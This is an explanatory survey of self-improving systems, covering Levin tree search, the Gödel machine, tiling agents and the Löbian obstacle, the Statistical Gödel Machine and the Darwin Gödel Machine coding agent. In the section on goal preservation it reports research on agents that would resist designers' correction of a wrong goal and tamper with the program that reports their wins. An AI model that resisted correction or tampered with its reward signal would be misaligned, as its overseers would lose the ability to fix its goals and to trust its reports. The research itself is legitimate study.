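Levin tree search (LTS) looks for a sequence of moves that solves a puzzle, and it can learn from its solutions which moves to try first. An LTS learner stores this experience in a policy, often a neural network, that takes the current position as input and gives each possible move a probability. The policy can therefore apply experience from one puzzle to similar positions in another. ALS instead stores its experience in a table of instruction probabilities, and OOPS stores whole programs. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) introduced LTS, and *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (Orseau and Lelis, 2021) trained the LTS policy on solutions the search found.

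Many of the experiments use Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

### Depth divided by probability

The possible sequences of moves form a tree. The root is the starting position, and every other node is the position after a particular sequence. *Expanding* a node means generating all the positions one move later. A node's probability is the product of the probabilities of the moves leading to it.

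LTS always expands the node with the lowest ratio of depth to probability. For example, a node four moves deep with a probability of 0.1 has a ratio of 40. A node ten moves deep with a probability of 0.5 has a ratio of 20, so LTS expands it first.

LTS uses depth where the original Levin search uses running time. A search guided by probability alone could get stuck. Suppose the policy gives probability 1/2 to a move into an endless corridor with only one way forward. Every node in the corridor then has probability 1/2, so the search would follow the corridor forever and never try a solution with probability 1/4. LTS gives corridor nodes lower priority the deeper they are, so it eventually turns to the solution.

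### The bound on expansions

LTS comes with a limit on the number of nodes it expands before it finds a solution. Suppose the solution has depth d and probability p, so that its cost is d/p. The proof has four steps:

1. LTS expands nodes in order of cost, so every node up to this point costs at most d/p.
2. Consider the last node on each branch of the search so far. Its depth is its cost times its probability, and so at most d/p times its probability.
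3. These last nodes have probabilities that add up to at most one, because each node divides its probability among its children. Their depths therefore add up to at most d/p.
4. Every node except the root lies on one of these branches, so there are at most 1 + d/p nodes in total.

For a solution of depth 20 with a probability of one in 10,000, the limit is 200,001 expansions. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis proved the bound in this form in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023). The 2018 version adds one to the depth, which gives a limit of 210,000.

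The bound is often loose because it counts a node once for every branch that passes through it. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) corrected this with a new bound, the sum of 1/p over all the nodes on the path. This bound depends on where the policy is uncertain. It is still 200,001 if only the first of the 20 moves is unlikely, but falls to about 27,000 if all 20 are equally uncertain and to 10,020 if only the last is unlikely.

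The proof applies to any search tree, not just those for puzzles. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving with Bounded Language Model Queries* (2026) uses LTS to search a language model's possible reasoning steps, with the same kind of limit on expansions.

### The training loop

Orseau and Lelis start with an untrained network and a large set of puzzles. The loop works as follows:

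1. Run LTS on every puzzle, and stop each search when it reaches a set budget of expansions.
2. After every 32 puzzles, adjust the policy to make the moves in the solutions found more likely.
3. If a whole round has solved no new puzzle, double the budget.
4. Start the next round with all the puzzles, including those already solved.

For Sokoban, the first budget was 2,000 expansions. Training is meant to reduce total search effort, so a solution that took 2,000 expansions has 20 times the weight of one that took 100. This weighting keeps the many easy puzzles from dominating it.

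Each update is a bias shift because it changes which sequences LTS tries first, and past successes determine the direction of the shift. The record is reliable because a sequence counts as a success only if it solves the puzzle. In the 2023 version, the learner stores a solution to every puzzle it has solved and trains on all the stored solutions in each round, so old solutions do not lose influence as they do in ALS.

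However, the loop keeps each new policy without testing whether it searches faster than the one before. The learner also cannot change the training method or the budget rule.

The 2018 results show why it helps to learn from the search itself. Orseau and colleagues had trained their policy without search, by letting it play one sequence of moves per level. It solved about 65 per cent of levels this way and never learned from solutions to the harder ones. With this policy, LTS solved all 1,000 test levels in 6.6 million expansions, but two levels accounted for about 3.9 million of them.

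In 2021, LTS needed only 2.6 million expansions for 1,000 Sokoban levels. Orseau and Lelis think this is because the search found solutions to harder levels during training. Their explanation is plausible because the earlier policy had a larger network, ten times as many training steps and extra rewards for partial progress.

### What a bad policy costs

The bound holds for any policy, but it is useful only if the policy gives the solution a reasonable probability. If the policy gives a necessary move zero probability, the bound is infinite and LTS may never find the solution.

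A common remedy is to reserve a little probability for every move. The 2023 version divides 0.1 per cent equally among the available moves, so with four moves each has a probability of at least 0.00025. If the policy would otherwise give every move of a 20-move solution a probability of 1, the reserve raises the bound by only about 2 per cent. If it would otherwise give one of those moves a probability of 0, the bound can be 4,000 times as high as if it had given that move a probability of 1, and with two such moves 16 million times as high.

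In the 2018 experiment, reserving 1 per cent reduced the total number of expansions from 6.6 million to 5.0 million. The search solved the hardest levels faster but the easier ones more slowly.

Another remedy is to average the policy's probabilities for whole sequences with those of a uniform policy, which treats all moves as equally likely. The bound is then at most twice that of the better of the two. This is a weak safeguard, because for a 20-move solution with four possible moves at each step, the uniform policy's bound is about 22 trillion expansions. LTS with a uniform policy solved only 88 of the 1,000 Sokoban levels within 100,000 expansions each.

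The bound also does not show whether training will help. A policy can become very good at the puzzles in its record and still assign a low probability to the solution of a new one.

### Sokoban, sliding tiles and Rubik's cube

In 2023, Orseau and colleagues replaced the neural network with *context models*, many small predictors that each use only a few details of the position, such as the squares next to the player. The policy multiplies their predictions, so a single predictor can effectively rule out a move. Training such a policy is a convex problem, so there are no false optima where training could get stuck, and it can come close to the best policy of this kind for the recorded solutions. This guarantee does not cover puzzles the learner has failed to solve.

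The table shows the results on test puzzles. The averages for the neural networks on sliding tiles cover only the few puzzles they solved.

| Puzzle | Policy or solver | Solved | Average expansions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Context models | 100% | 2,132 |
| Sokoban | Neural network | 100% | 2,640 |
| 24 sliding tiles | Context models | 100% | 5,667 |
| 24 sliding tiles | Neural network | 0.9% | 39,006 |
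| Rubik's cube | Context models | 100% | 498 |
| Rubik's cube | DeepCubeA, an earlier solver | 100% | About 600,000 |

The sliding-tile puzzles were hard to learn from because the training set contained no very easy ones. Both policies used the same training puzzles and initial budget, so the type of model explains why one failed and the other succeeded. In 2021, Orseau and Lelis had also tested weighted A\*, an older search method guided by a *heuristic*, here a learned estimate of the number of moves left. It solved all 1,000 test puzzles without a policy, using an average of 1,990 expansions.

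The result for Rubik's cube needs two qualifications. DeepCubeA looks for short solutions, and its solutions averaged 21.5 moves, compared with 81.7 for LTS. The researchers also trained LTS first on cubes scrambled with at most five random turns, then gradually increased the number. As with OOPS, the designers helped the system partly by ordering the tasks.

### Starting without any solutions

If the first round solves nothing, the learner has nothing to train on. It can raise the budget, but on hard puzzles the number of solutions often grows only with the logarithm of the budget. A high budget also wastes time on puzzles the learner still can't solve. The 2023 version therefore halves the budget after a round that increases the number of solved puzzles by at least a quarter. Otherwise, it raises the budget enough to roughly double the total effort.

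This is not always enough. *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (Tuero, Buro and Lelis, 2025) tested LTS on a grid version of the travelling salesman problem, in which the player must visit every city and return to the first. In 16 hours, LTS made 1.1 billion expansions and solved none of the 10,000 training puzzles.

One way around the problem is to learn from another program's solutions. *Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks* (2022) trained networks for Sokoban on an existing solver's plans. This gives the learner a good start, but only for puzzles that another program can already solve.

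Tuero and colleagues instead learn from failed searches. A search that doesn't reach the goal still shows how to get from one position to another. Their method groups the positions in the search tree into clusters with many connections inside them and few between them. It then picks positions in neighbouring clusters and trains the policy to get from one to the other, treating the second as a *subgoal*.

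With subgoals, LTS solved all 10,000 travelling salesman puzzles in under five hours. It did much worse on two other hard games. In CraftWorld, where the player collects materials and makes tools, LTS solved 9 training puzzles with subgoals and 73 without. In BoulderDash, where the player collects diamonds to unlock an exit, it solved 31 with subgoals and 16 without. Adding a learned heuristic to the subgoals raised the totals to 9,985 in CraftWorld and 10,000 in BoulderDash.

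In BoulderDash, the subgoal method was already much more efficient when it trained only on solutions, and adding failed searches improved it further. Tuero and colleagues suspect that the clusters in Sokoban did not correspond to useful stages of the puzzle.

### Rerooting: new searches from promising positions

A long solution can have a tiny probability even if it consists of several easy stages, because LTS multiplies the probabilities of all the moves. In 2024, Orseau and colleagues proposed √LTS (root-LTS), which in effect starts a new search at every node it visits. A *rerooter* gives each node a weight that determines the share of the total effort spent on the search from that node.

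Suppose every position offers two equally likely moves and the solution is 30 moves deep. The bound for LTS is about 2.1 billion expansions. If the rerooter gives weight only to the root and to the positions on the solution path at depths 10 and 20, the bound falls to about 8,200, because the search then solves three ten-move problems in sequence.

A poor rerooter spreads search effort over many useless positions. However, suitably adjusting the weights keeps the bound for root-LTS at most a logarithmic factor above the LTS bound.

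Orseau and colleagues illustrated the method on one Sokoban level, giving extra weight to positions where the player had just pushed a box onto a marked square. Root-LTS solved the level in 1,853 steps, while the bound for LTS was about 196 million. The comparison overstates the likely speed-up, because LTS may need far fewer steps than its bound and the researchers designed the level to show the strengths of rerooting.

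These weights were set by hand. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) presents three ways to calculate them automatically. The first gives more weight to positions in small clusters, which are often newly discovered regions such as a room behind a locked door. The second gives more weight to positions that a learned heuristic estimates are close to the goal. The third adds the two weights together.

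The table shows how many training puzzles each method solved and, in brackets, the total number of expansions in millions. There were 49,000 puzzles for Sokoban and 10,000 for each of the other games. Training stopped when a method could solve 95 per cent of a separate set of puzzles or ran out of time.

| Method | BoulderDash | CraftWorld | Travelling salesman | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTS | 106 (1,463) | 315 (804) | 10,000 (1,654) | 47,378 (173) |
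| Subgoals and heuristic | 10,000 (94) | 9,998 (252) | 10,000 (23) | 47,452 (127) |
| Rerooting by clusters | 9,996 (129) | 9,507 (479) | 10,000 (68) | 47,564 (171) |
| Rerooting by heuristic | 9,999 (24) | 9,939 (165) | 10,000 (694) | 47,799 (100) |
| Rerooting by both | 9,996 (28) | 9,925 (156) | 10,000 (13) | 47,757 (95) |

Rerooting made the largest difference where LTS had hardly any solutions to learn from. The clusters are particularly useful at the start because the learner can find them without solving any puzzles, whereas the heuristic has to be learned from solutions and can mislead the search at first. This may be why rerooting by heuristic alone took ten times as many expansions as rerooting by clusters in the travelling salesman puzzles.

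In Sokoban, where LTS already learned well, the gain was smaller. On the test levels, weighted A\* needed 1,201 expansions on average, fewer than any rerooting method. The best rerooting method needed 1,736 with its standard settings.

Clusters also become less useful when a puzzle contains many irrelevant details. BoulderDash has dirt squares that disappear when the player walks over them, which creates a huge number of slightly different positions. When dirt filled half the squares, rerooting by clusters solved only 605 of the 10,000 training puzzles, while the other two rerooting methods solved more than 9,900. Tuero and colleagues found about twice as many connections across each cluster boundary as in levels with 10 per cent dirt, which meant the clusters were less distinct.

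## The Gödel machine: accepting a change only after a proof

The Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. No one has built a complete one. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired it. Almost all of the machine's software belongs to its policy, so a rewrite can change how it acts, how it learns and how it searches for proofs.

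### A problem solver and a proof searcher

The machine runs two programs side by side. The *problem solver* acts in the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The *proof searcher* searches for a proof that some rewrite of the software would be beneficial.

Every proof starts from axioms, which describe:

- how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- what computation and actions cost, and which inputs count as reward
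- how the environment may respond, which can be as vague as a set of possible probability distributions
- the initial software, including the proof searcher itself
- the goal, in the form of a utility function, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life

The machine also has the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability. Its software can store a description of itself without circularity, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

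The proof searcher tests *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs. A technique can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording the current contents of part of the memory, so it cannot insert an invalid step. The technique also writes a candidate program, called *switchprog*, that would carry out the rewrite.

### The target theorem

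The machine runs switchprog once it has proved a *target theorem* of this form:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

Here u is the utility function, s(t₁) is the machine's internal state at time t₁, and Env(t₁) is the state of the environment. The symbol ⊕ means "with this bit set as shown". Setting the bit to 1 starts switchprog, and leaving it at 0 continues the current software, including its search for other rewrites. The theorem means that switching at time t₁ is worth more than continuing to search. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the theorem takes time, and if the machine can't finish checking before t₁, it does not switch.

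Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 unit of reward per step. If it keeps searching, after 100 steps it will find a program that earns 3 units per step. Continuing to search is therefore worth 100 + 2,700 = 2,800 units. A rewrite that earns 2 units per step but deletes the proof searcher is worth only 2,000 units, so its target theorem is false. If the rewrite kept the searcher, it would be worth 200 + 2,700 = 2,900 units, and its target theorem would be true.

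This comparison is the whole argument for what Schmidhuber calls global optimality. The value of continuing to search already includes every rewrite the searcher would find later. If one of these made waiting the better choice, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not prove it from sound axioms. The machine therefore doesn't accept a small improvement that rules out a larger one it would have found.

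The value of switching likewise accounts for every later rewrite the new software would make. A proof that a rewrite is good therefore covers its effects on learning, on learning to learn, and so on, without a separate proof for each level.

### What the optimality is relative to

The theorem compares switching only with what the current searcher would go on to do, so a "globally optimal" rewrite may not produce the best possible program. If a program earning 10 units per step exists but the searcher would never find it, the machine can still make a "globally optimal" rewrite to one earning 2.

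The result also depends on the utility function and the axioms. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If they include a rule that pressing a lever brings reward, and the lever is broken, the machine may prove that it should spend its lifetime pressing the lever. Weaker axioms are more likely to be true, but fewer target theorems follow from them.

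### Prediction instead of a trial

SSA makes a change first and undoes it later if the reward rate has not risen. The Gödel machine has to prove the benefit in advance, so it needs no trial. This matters for a learner with a single life, which may not survive a bad trial. If a change sends a robot into a ditch, undoing the change won't get it out. A Gödel machine could avoid the ditch if its axioms let it predict the fall.

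A proof also avoids SSA's problem with chance, because a target theorem compares expected utilities and a lucky run cannot make it true.

In return, the designer must supply a formal model of the machine and its environment, whereas SSA needs only a clock and a count of reward. The Gödel machine can still use experience by recording past inputs and rewards as facts to use in a proof. However, these facts support a conclusion about the future only if the axioms connect the past to the future.

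### Useful changes that the machine cannot prove useful

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and with axioms that a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine therefore has to ignore a beneficial rewrite if the system cannot prove that it is beneficial. Schmidhuber replies that humans could not prove the benefit either. This is a fair reply about proof, but people often adopt improvements based on tests, and the machine's acceptance rule does not allow that.

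Some target theorems should be easy to prove. Suppose the initial problem solver prepares for a very long time before acting, and the axioms describe a world in which pressing a lever always gives a reward. A short proof can then show that the machine should stop preparing and press the lever. The machine only needs to show that switching has a higher utility than continuing to prepare, without calculating either utility exactly. Small rewrites may also be easier to justify than complete ones, because most of the software stays the same.

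The time needed to find a proof is a more immediate limit. Schmidhuber's initial searcher applies Levin search to proof techniques, and it can use OOPS to reuse techniques that have already succeeded. Like any Levin search, it is slow to find improbable programs. With 50 equally likely instructions, a technique of ten instructions has a probability of about one in 10¹⁷. Finding such a technique could take about 30 years at a billion steps per second, even if the technique ran for only ten steps.

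The machine may later replace the searcher with a faster one, but the slow searcher must first find the proof that justifies the replacement. Michael Zhang, a PhD student at Toronto, objects that assuming a searcher that can work with such expected utilities "almost feels like cheating", because the searcher is the hard part of the problem. The optimality theorem still holds, but the objection means that it gives little idea of how soon a real machine would improve.

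### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A rewrite may affect decisions the machine has not yet considered. To approve it, the machine has to trust its future self without knowing exactly what that self will do. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this problem in agents that approve successors very similar to themselves. These are called *tiling* agents because the design repeats from one generation to the next.

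Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved that the action serves its goal, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule. To justify building it, the agent would naturally argue that the successor will act only on what it has proved, and that whatever it proves is true. If the successor uses the same axioms, the agent generally cannot prove the second claim.

The reason is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a formal system can prove "if this system proves X, then X is true", it can already prove X. For example, suppose a system could prove "if this system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 is true". Because it can also prove that 0 = 1 is false, it could infer that it will never prove 0 = 1. This would prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed no consistent system of this kind can do.

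An agent can trust a successor with suitably weaker axioms, but the next successor would need still weaker ones, so the agents would lose reasoning power with each generation. This difficulty is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

The obstacle is consistent with Schmidhuber's theorem, which concerns only rewrites whose target theorems the machine has proved, but it suggests that such proofs may be harder to obtain than they appear. For example, Schmidhuber expects that it may be easy to justify doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But a faster searcher is useful mainly because it leads to later rewrites sooner, so the machine has to show that those rewrites will be good. In a limited lifetime it could find only finitely many proofs, and in principle it could check them all in advance, but that would require the same search it wanted to speed up.

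Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed technical ways around the obstacle but did not consider the underlying problem solved. Another approach replaces certainty with probability. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch proofs that certain agents never strictly prefer a self-modifying action to the best ordinary one. In their most informative theorem, the agent knows that its later choices will follow the same decision rule, but not what they will be.

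The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Each self-modification must change the agent's response to only one observation and must not force further self-modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its best later action at least as highly as it would if it already knew which action that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

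*Tiling Without Omniscience* shows that when this estimate is slightly too low, the error carries over to the conclusion without growing. An error of at most 0.01 can therefore make a self-modification look better by at most 0.01. The agent would still have to reduce the error to zero as it learns, and the result does not guarantee that it can.

### When an agent keeps its goal

A machine that can rewrite all its software might also replace its goal with one that is easier to achieve. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum.

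| Agent | Which utility function it uses to judge the future | Whether it accounts for changes in its behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either way | Replaces its goal |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | No | Is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Yes | Makes only changes that do no harm by its present goal |

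Suppose an agent discounts utility by 10 per cent per step and expects to earn 0.5 per step by playing well, for a total of 5. The hedonistic agent calculates that changing its utility function would give it 1 per step, for a total of 10, so it makes the change. The realistic agent recognises that its future self would no longer care about winning and so would play carelessly. If careless play would earn 0.1 per step under its current utility function, the change is worth only 1 in total, and the agent rejects it.

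The target theorem follows the realistic pattern because it evaluates a rewrite using the current utility function and accounts for how the new software will behave. Schmidhuber therefore allows the machine to change its utility function only if the change is provably better according to the old one.

If the designers gave the realistic agent the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also remove a rule that makes it explore, if exploring lowers its expected utility. The theorem assumes that the agent starts with an optimal policy and knows what each self-modification would do, which is unrealistic for a learner. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its inputs. The chess player might keep its goal of winning but alter the program that reports who has won, much as H59 altered EURISKO's list of discoverers.

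### Attempts at implementation

*A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) addresses the practical problem of implementing a Gödel machine. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Steunebrink said that work on building one was ongoing.

When Schmidhuber wrote his paper, he had to answer the objection that computers could not prove difficult theorems without human help. That objection is much weaker now that language models can write substantial proofs that a computer can check. Such proofs could help justify narrow rewrites, such as replacing a subroutine with a faster one that always gives the same output.

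A target theorem must also show that the switch is worth more than further search, which requires a formal model of the environment and of the machine's later behaviour. Better theorem provers do not supply that model. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) write in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that obtaining the model and the proof is the main practical difficulty for complex learning systems.

### Replacing the proof with a confidence bound

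Certainty can be much harder to reach than a low risk of error. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) tested learners that ask a teacher for answers until they can work without one. In one setting, only 1 per cent of inputs came from the full range of cases. A statistical rule that aimed for an error rate of at most 2 per cent let the learner stop asking the teacher in 91 per cent of trials. A rule that required certainty about every input did so in 5 per cent of trials when the learner had to wait for informative examples to appear.

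The learner achieved certainty in every trial when it had a correct description of the problem's structure and could choose its questions. But Lu proves that no general procedure can derive such a description from arbitrary programs.

The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) of Wu and colleagues applies the statistical approach to self-modification. It accepts a change when a test gives enough evidence that the new version scores higher than the current one. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, also replaces proofs with benchmark tests, but SGM adds a limit on the risk of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement. It works as follows:

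1. Propose changes and screen them on development data.
2. Choose one candidate and fix the candidate, the current version and the test.
3. Reserve part of a total error budget for this attempt.
4. Compare the two versions on newly drawn examples, and adopt the candidate only if the evidence meets the reserved error level.
5. Record the attempt, even if it failed, and continue from the resulting version.

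If the total risk of error must stay within 5 per cent, one possible schedule allows a risk of 2.5 per cent on the first attempt, 0.83 per cent on the second and 0.42 per cent on the third. Attempt k is allowed 5/(k(k + 1)) per cent. The chance of at least one error is no greater than the sum of these risks, which never exceeds 5 per cent, however many attempts there are.

This guarantee is much weaker than a target theorem. It covers the score on a specified set or distribution of examples, not all future utility, and it doesn't compare adopting a change with continuing to search. A system that rejects every change also satisfies it. The system must not be able to modify the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget, whereas a Gödel machine may rewrite its own proof searcher. SGM also needs to run both versions on comparable examples, which a learner with a single life and no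 resets often cannot do.

Confirming a small improvement takes many examples. For one simple test, 2(√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²/μ² examples are enough, where μ is the true improvement, α is the reserved error level and β is the acceptable chance of missing the improvement. If the improvement is one percentage point and β is 10 per cent, about 236,000 examples are enough on the first attempt and about 368,000 on the tenth. Halving the improvement quadruples both numbers.

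Wu and colleagues tried several acceptance rules on a program that chose settings for numerical integration. With the looser of two accuracy targets, a rule based only on a quick screening test accepted at least one non-improving change in 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs. SGM made no such errors and raised the final success rate from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent, but it used about nine times as many comparisons. A simpler rule, which allowed each test a 5 per cent risk of error but did not limit the total risk, also made no such errors and used slightly fewer comparisons than SGM.

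In simulations with random effects, the overall budget reduced errors. At least one error occurred in 0.15 to 0.20 per cent of runs with SGM, compared with 3.35 to 3.95 per cent with the simpler rule. However, nearly all the errors it prevented involved accepting changes that made no difference. SGM also rejected more useful changes and ended with lower utility, so these experiments show little practical benefit from the stricter guarantee.

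The researchers also used SGM to train an image classifier. The first candidate continued training with a lower learning rate. In 25,000 random draws from the test pool, the candidate was right and the current version wrong 3,941 times, while the reverse happened 954 times, so SGM adopted the candidate. The next candidate had gained 0.43 percentage points on the development data, but in the new test the counts were 401 and 405, and SGM rejected it. On a separate set of images, the adopted version raised accuracy from 65.4 to 77.4 per cent, while the rejected one would have added only 0.04 points. This shows that the procedure works on a real learning system, but two attempts are too few to test a guarantee about long sequences of changes.

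Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence from each attempt has a fixed limit, the expected number of accepted changes is finite, even over an unlimited run. The system can avoid this by collecting more evidence as it goes on, but each further improvement then takes more work to confirm.

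## The Darwin Gödel Machine: a coding agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a system of coding agents that rewrite their own source code. It tests each new version on programming tasks, whereas a Gödel machine would need a proof that the new version is better. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), who introduced the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice. For example, a tool for running tests would seem to help a coding agent, but it may confuse the agent if it was designed for a different setup.

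Each agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools around the model. The model reads the task, chooses tools and writes code. An agent can edit its scaffold, but the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed.

The first agent had a deliberately simple scaffold with one prompt and two tools. One tool ran commands. The other could display and edit only whole files, so changing a single line with it meant rewriting the entire file.

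Incremental self-improvement searched for useful changes by drawing instructions at random, and random changes to a Python program would nearly always break it. A language model has learned from a large amount of human code, so the changes it proposes are much more likely to work. In their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) see this smaller search space as the main advantage of current systems over earlier ones.

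### SWE-bench and Polyglot

SWE-bench tasks come from real problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must solve the problem. Its solution has to pass hidden tests, some of which check that the problem is gone and others that the rest of the code still works (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had reviewed.

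Polyglot has 225 exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Most require the agent to write a single file from scratch. Polyglot is less widely used than SWE-bench, so its tasks are less likely to be in a model's training data.

### One cycle of self-modification

The DGM stores its agents in an archive, a tree in which each agent is linked to the one that produced it. On SWE-bench, one cycle works as follows:

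1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Show a separate language model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. This model proposes one improvement and describes it as a feature request.
3. Let the parent carry out the request on a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. Test the child on 10 tasks, and discard it if it does not run or can no longer edit code.
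5. Test it on 50 more tasks and add it to the archive with its score.

If a child solves more than 40 per cent of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best agents, the DGM tests it on another 140.

In step 2, o1 is also given the hidden tests for the failed task, so its output could in principle reveal the answer. It is prompted for improvements that would help with any project. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of memorised solutions.

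The DGM chooses parents at random, but favours agents that score well and have few children. Let αᵢ be the proportion of tasks that agent i has solved, and nᵢ the number of its children that can edit code. The agent's weight is

wᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + nᵢ)

An agent's probability of being chosen is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Only an agent with a perfect score is excluded. The table shows the probabilities for an archive of three agents.

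| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 9 | 0.050 | 22% |
| B | 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 58% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 20% |

Agent A has the best score, but the DGM has already tried nine working changes to it. Agent B is therefore the most likely parent, and even agent C has almost the same chance as A.

### Why weaker versions stay in the archive

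A child only has to run and be able to edit code to enter the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Its score affects how often the DGM builds on it.

SSA, in contrast, may undo a change before a further modification can make it useful. In the SWE-bench run, the lineage of the best agent includes two agents that scored lower than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A rule that required every child to beat its parent would have ended this lineage at iteration 4.

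The archive also lets the DGM try several versions of the same idea. For example, different agents tried to build a more precise editing tool. One version replaced a given piece of text with another, but only if the text occurred exactly once in the file. Many later agents descended from this version. Another version could edit by line or by token, and checked the context before saving. Zhang and colleagues report that these differences in implementation can strongly affect performance.

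A weak agent in the archive does little harm because, like a stored program in OOPS, it does nothing until the system selects it. Unlike SSA, the DGM can run every agent on the same tasks from the same starting point.

However, an agent's weight depends on its own score, and a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore evaluates agents by their descendants' results.

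### From 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations on each benchmark, producing one new agent per iteration. On SWE-bench, 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code. That run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the self-modifications in both runs. It also solved the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's o3-mini solved the Polyglot tasks.

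| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, tasks used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The gain on Polyglot was 24 percentage points on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only 16.5 on the full benchmark. Some of the difference is expected, because the agent with the highest score on a small set of tasks is likely to have been lucky or to suit those tasks particularly well.

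The SWE-bench result may be too high for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent on 200 tasks, including those that had guided the search, and did not report a score for all 500. The 200 tasks also come from only three of the 12 projects, and about three quarters come from one, the web framework Django.

OpenHands, an agent designed by people, solved 51.0 per cent of the same 200 tasks with the same language model. At the time, it was the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. The DGM thus found a scaffold that performed about as well without human designers, though it started from a much weaker one.

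The changes that led to the best agents were ordinary engineering improvements. The agents learned to:

- view selected lines of a file and replace specific pieces of text
- try again, up to three times in all, if a solution was empty or changed only test files
- take earlier attempts into account when making a new one
- produce several solutions and have a language model choose the best

Some of these changes make the agent do more work on each task. Zhang and colleagues report that the better agents cost more to run than the first one, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. The DGM's score does not include this cost, whereas the reward rate in SSA includes the time a learner spends. Part of the rise in the DGM's score may therefore come from more computation per task.

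### Transfer to other models and languages

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the new scaffolds were useful for more than one model or set of tasks. They ran the best agents with other models and on the other benchmark, without further changes to the agents' code.

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
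| Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot, using the best agent from SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the best agent from Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The scaffold developed on SWE-bench transferred well. It helped a newer Claude model more than the one used in the search, and it did nearly as well on Polyglot as the scaffold developed on that benchmark.

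The Polyglot scaffold transferred less well. With the two Claude models, it solved only about three more of the 225 tasks than the first agent, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but the scaffold may have mainly made up for weaknesses of o3-mini.

In another run, the DGM used only Python tasks from Polyglot. The resulting agent did about as well on the other languages as an agent from a run with tasks in all six languages, so the changes were not specific to Python.

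### Runs without self-modification or without an archive

The early experiments with incremental self-improvement included no comparison with a fixed improver. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison by having the first agent carry out every modification and keeping the rest of the system the same. Better agents could still become parents, but they no longer edited their own code.

They also tested a version without an archive, which always modified the latest agent that could still edit code. A third variant kept the archive but always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

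| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modify the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

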